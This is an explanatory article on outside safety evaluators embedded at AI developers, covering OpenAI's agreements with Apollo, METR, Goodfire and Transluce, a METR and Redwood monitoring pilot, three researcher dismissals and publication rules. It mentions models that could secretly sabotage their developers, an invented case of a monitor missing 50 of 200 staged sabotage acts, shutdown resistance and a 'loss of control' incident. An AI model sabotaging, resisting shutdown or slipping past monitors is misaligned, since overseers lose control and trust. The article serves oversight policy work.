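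Apollo Research argued in late September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to do embedded work, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the argument is sound for any model that a developer uses internally for months before release.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, had investigated that incident on site at OpenAI for six days. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not send requests to the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

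Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". The phrase has no settled meaning, but Charnock and colleagues sensibly suggest that it should mean the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers.

A weaker commitment followed on 29 September, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A developer could arguably keep this pledge by having an auditor read documents the developer had selected, without giving anyone employee-like access.

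By then Anthropic had announced its partnership with Accenture, whose evaluators were to have such access. Neither company addressed in its press release the conflict of interest created by Accenture's other business with Anthropic. METR's review of the incidents in Irregular's tests gives Anthropic a second outside reviewer, though for a narrower purpose.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. OpenAI linked the work to the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier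 and much stronger pledge.

The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. They will check four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests did not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

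METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run but will presumably have to ask for more access if it suspects that a problem began in another one. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it seems closer to consulting than to auditing.

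The outside evaluators are not treated quite like employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

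Apollo wanted more access. It considers the same access as an employee necessary for a truly independent assessment, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* ("OpenAI takes in six evaluators from Apollo Research"). The article includes an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research: if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being switched off, an outsider needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

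OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This explanation is plausible for a first phase, and the access is much deeper than most evaluators get. OpenAI could make its promise easier to check by publishing which restrictions it plans to lift and when.

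### What Apollo may publish

Apollo plans two reports, one on what training encourages models to do and one on testing, internal use and detection. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can check them.

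A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Apollo may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

In this invented example, Apollo stages 200 acts of sabotage and OpenAI's monitor misses 50 of them, all because of one gap in its rules. An engineer also mentions that nobody read the monitor's alerts for 12 days in August.

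OpenAI could reasonably ask Apollo to remove the description of the gap, because an attacker, or a model that encountered the report, might exploit it. Apollo would then publish the 25% figure, explain that it had left out the cause, and warn that readers could not check whether all 50 failures were alike. OpenAI could not demand that Apollo delete the figure just because it looked bad, but it might still argue that the figure was confidential because attackers could use it to estimate their odds. Apollo does not name anyone to settle such a dispute in its summary of the terms.

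The 12 days came from a conversation, so Apollo would ask OpenAI to confirm them. If OpenAI did, the report could include them. If it refused, Apollo could look for other evidence, such as a log of when staff opened each alert. If the log had no entries for those days, Apollo could publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation.

Without that log, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and that Apollo therefore could not judge whether staff acted on alerts. Readers would know what Apollo had been unable to establish, but they would have to interpret the refusal carefully, because OpenAI might be concealing a failure or the engineer might have been wrong.

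Asking for confirmation could also expose the engineer, because OpenAI would learn that somebody mentioned the unread alerts. If only three employees are approved to discuss monitoring, their managers could probably guess who it was. Apollo should therefore look for the log first and ask for an attestation only if it finds nothing.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

METR and Redwood had accepted much tighter terms for a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors and restricts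 its own agents. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Both organisations said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

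Under those terms, the internal report could have included the whole invented finding, while the summary mentioned only that the monitor had weaknesses. Readers would not have known whether the evaluators had left out the 25% for brevity or OpenAI had removed it. Apollo's right to explain redactions is therefore an improvement. The pilot was still useful because OpenAI could fix faults using details that would have been dangerous to publish.

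According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each developer it assessed, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. This gives a developer more control than a right to request redactions, because information stays secret until the developer agrees to release it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

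Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. The dispute that followed matters to outside evaluators because they depend on employees who feel free to answer their questions.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply, "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

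KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Wang's account that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. This explanation does not involve an evaluator, but she too warned that employees who work closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

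OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note from the company's research leaders. They say an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

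Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers cannot easily disprove an accusation that they say nobody has spelled out to them. Both sides may be partly right, since an employee could break a policy by giving METR something it needed for the investigation. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from Korbak, if his account is accurate.

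Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed with four organisations in November, including METR, so it did not end the relationship. Their worry that colleagues would say less to evaluators is harder to check, because such decisions leave no record.

In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz calls such rules "a key early test". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

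The agreement with Apollo covers part of this by listing the employees who may talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the agreement requires OpenAI to be involved before a substantive conversation. This requirement would deter an employee who wanted to report a manager for hiding a failed test.

Written rules should also cover what employees may say. Approved employees could discuss anything within the scope of the assessment except a short list of items, such as passwords, customers' data and unannounced products. A named person would decide unclear cases in writing within a day. Employees also need a confidential way to reach the evaluators about serious concerns. Anyone accused of saying too much should get the accusation in writing and a chance to respond.

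Suppose METR asks an engineer for the records of a training run that its agreement with the developer doesn't mention. Without a rule for such requests, she has to guess whether sending the records is part of her job or grounds for dismissal. If there is a rule, she forwards the request, gets written approval and keeps a copy, which she can show if a new manager later accuses her of leaking the records.

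### Secrets, money and independence

The Straits Times mentions developers' fear that evaluators working inside a company could take proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because someone who works on site will also overhear things that have nothing to do with the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, vetting them and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor.

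Most of these measures protect secrets without affecting what the evaluator concludes. On-site work may be safer than sending sensitive files to a small organisation with weaker security. Some evaluators also take their own precautions. Apollo Research, for example, shares sensitive information with as few people as practical.

If an evaluator works on the developer's devices, though, the developer might see the evaluator's questions, drafts and suspicions as the work proceeds, because employers can usually monitor the computers they issue. The two sides could agree that only a security officer may open the monitoring records, and only after a suspected leak.

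Developers also worry about legal and reputational trouble. California sued OpenAI in the same week that it announced the four agreements, according to ITPro, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". A detailed outside report could become evidence in such a case. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to handle disclosures required by law, which would reduce surprises, although no evaluator can promise to keep its findings from a court.

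Evaluators have less bargaining power than developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms to them". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. An evaluator that turns down poor terms may lose the work to a less demanding competitor.

Money complicates this further for Goodfire, as well as for METR and Accenture. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, although the company may hope for another offer.

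A ban on all payments from developers would probably exclude many small evaluators, who can't afford to keep six people in a developer's office for four months. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that an independent body distributes. That would remove the direct financial link between a developer and its evaluator, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer for access.

Selective disclosure can start well before a report is redacted, because a developer can influence the findings by choosing the training run, dates and employees that the evaluation covers. If an evaluator accurately reports that it found no sabotage in one run, readers may assume the finding applies to the whole company. Protecting trade secrets justifies controls on what information leaves the company, but it is a much weaker reason to restrict which questions an evaluator may investigate, particularly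 once the developer has vetted the evaluator and issued the computer it uses.

### Remedies for access and publication

Evaluators usually have to justify their requests for access. Charnock and colleagues recommend instead that an evaluator receive any information it asks for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. If METR asked for records of another training run, OpenAI could not simply reply that their agreement didn't cover them.

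They also want assessments to run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Where that is not yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews in the meantime. A four-month pilot can examine how OpenAI works this winter, but by next summer the company may have new models and a different monitor.

On publication, their proposal goes further than Apollo's terms.

| Arrangement | What the public gets | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
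|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot | A broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo pilot | Two reports | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Sensitive information, under a narrowly defined right | Whether redactions matter to its conclusions |

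Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep editorial control and list in its reports any recommendations the developer has not yet carried out. The developer would make a senior employee responsible for the response and publish its own plan. The evaluator could take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The proposal would eventually add a government body as a last resort.

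This would resolve several of the problems with the November agreements. In the hypothetical example, Apollo could take the refused attestation to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members could ask OpenAI's staff about the 12 days. But the committee is part of OpenAI, so it might side with management. The parties could also name an outside arbiter to read the disputed passage and decide within two weeks whether it was confidential or merely embarrassing.

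Under continuous assessment, evaluators who spend years in a developer's offices may come to see problems as the developer does, or hope to work there. Rotating the evaluators would help, but each new team would need time to learn the systems.

The bigger weakness is that a developer can still refuse access. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors usually have legal authority to enter, whereas these evaluators need the developer's permission. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. Such laws would go further than the audits Illinois will require.

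Charnock and colleagues also list unannounced assessments, timed by the evaluator, as an option for embedded work. An evaluator with a standing agreement could arrive without notice and ask for the previous day's alerts. The developer would have no time to prepare, and its security staff could check the evaluator's badge, so they would not mistake the evaluator for an attacker.
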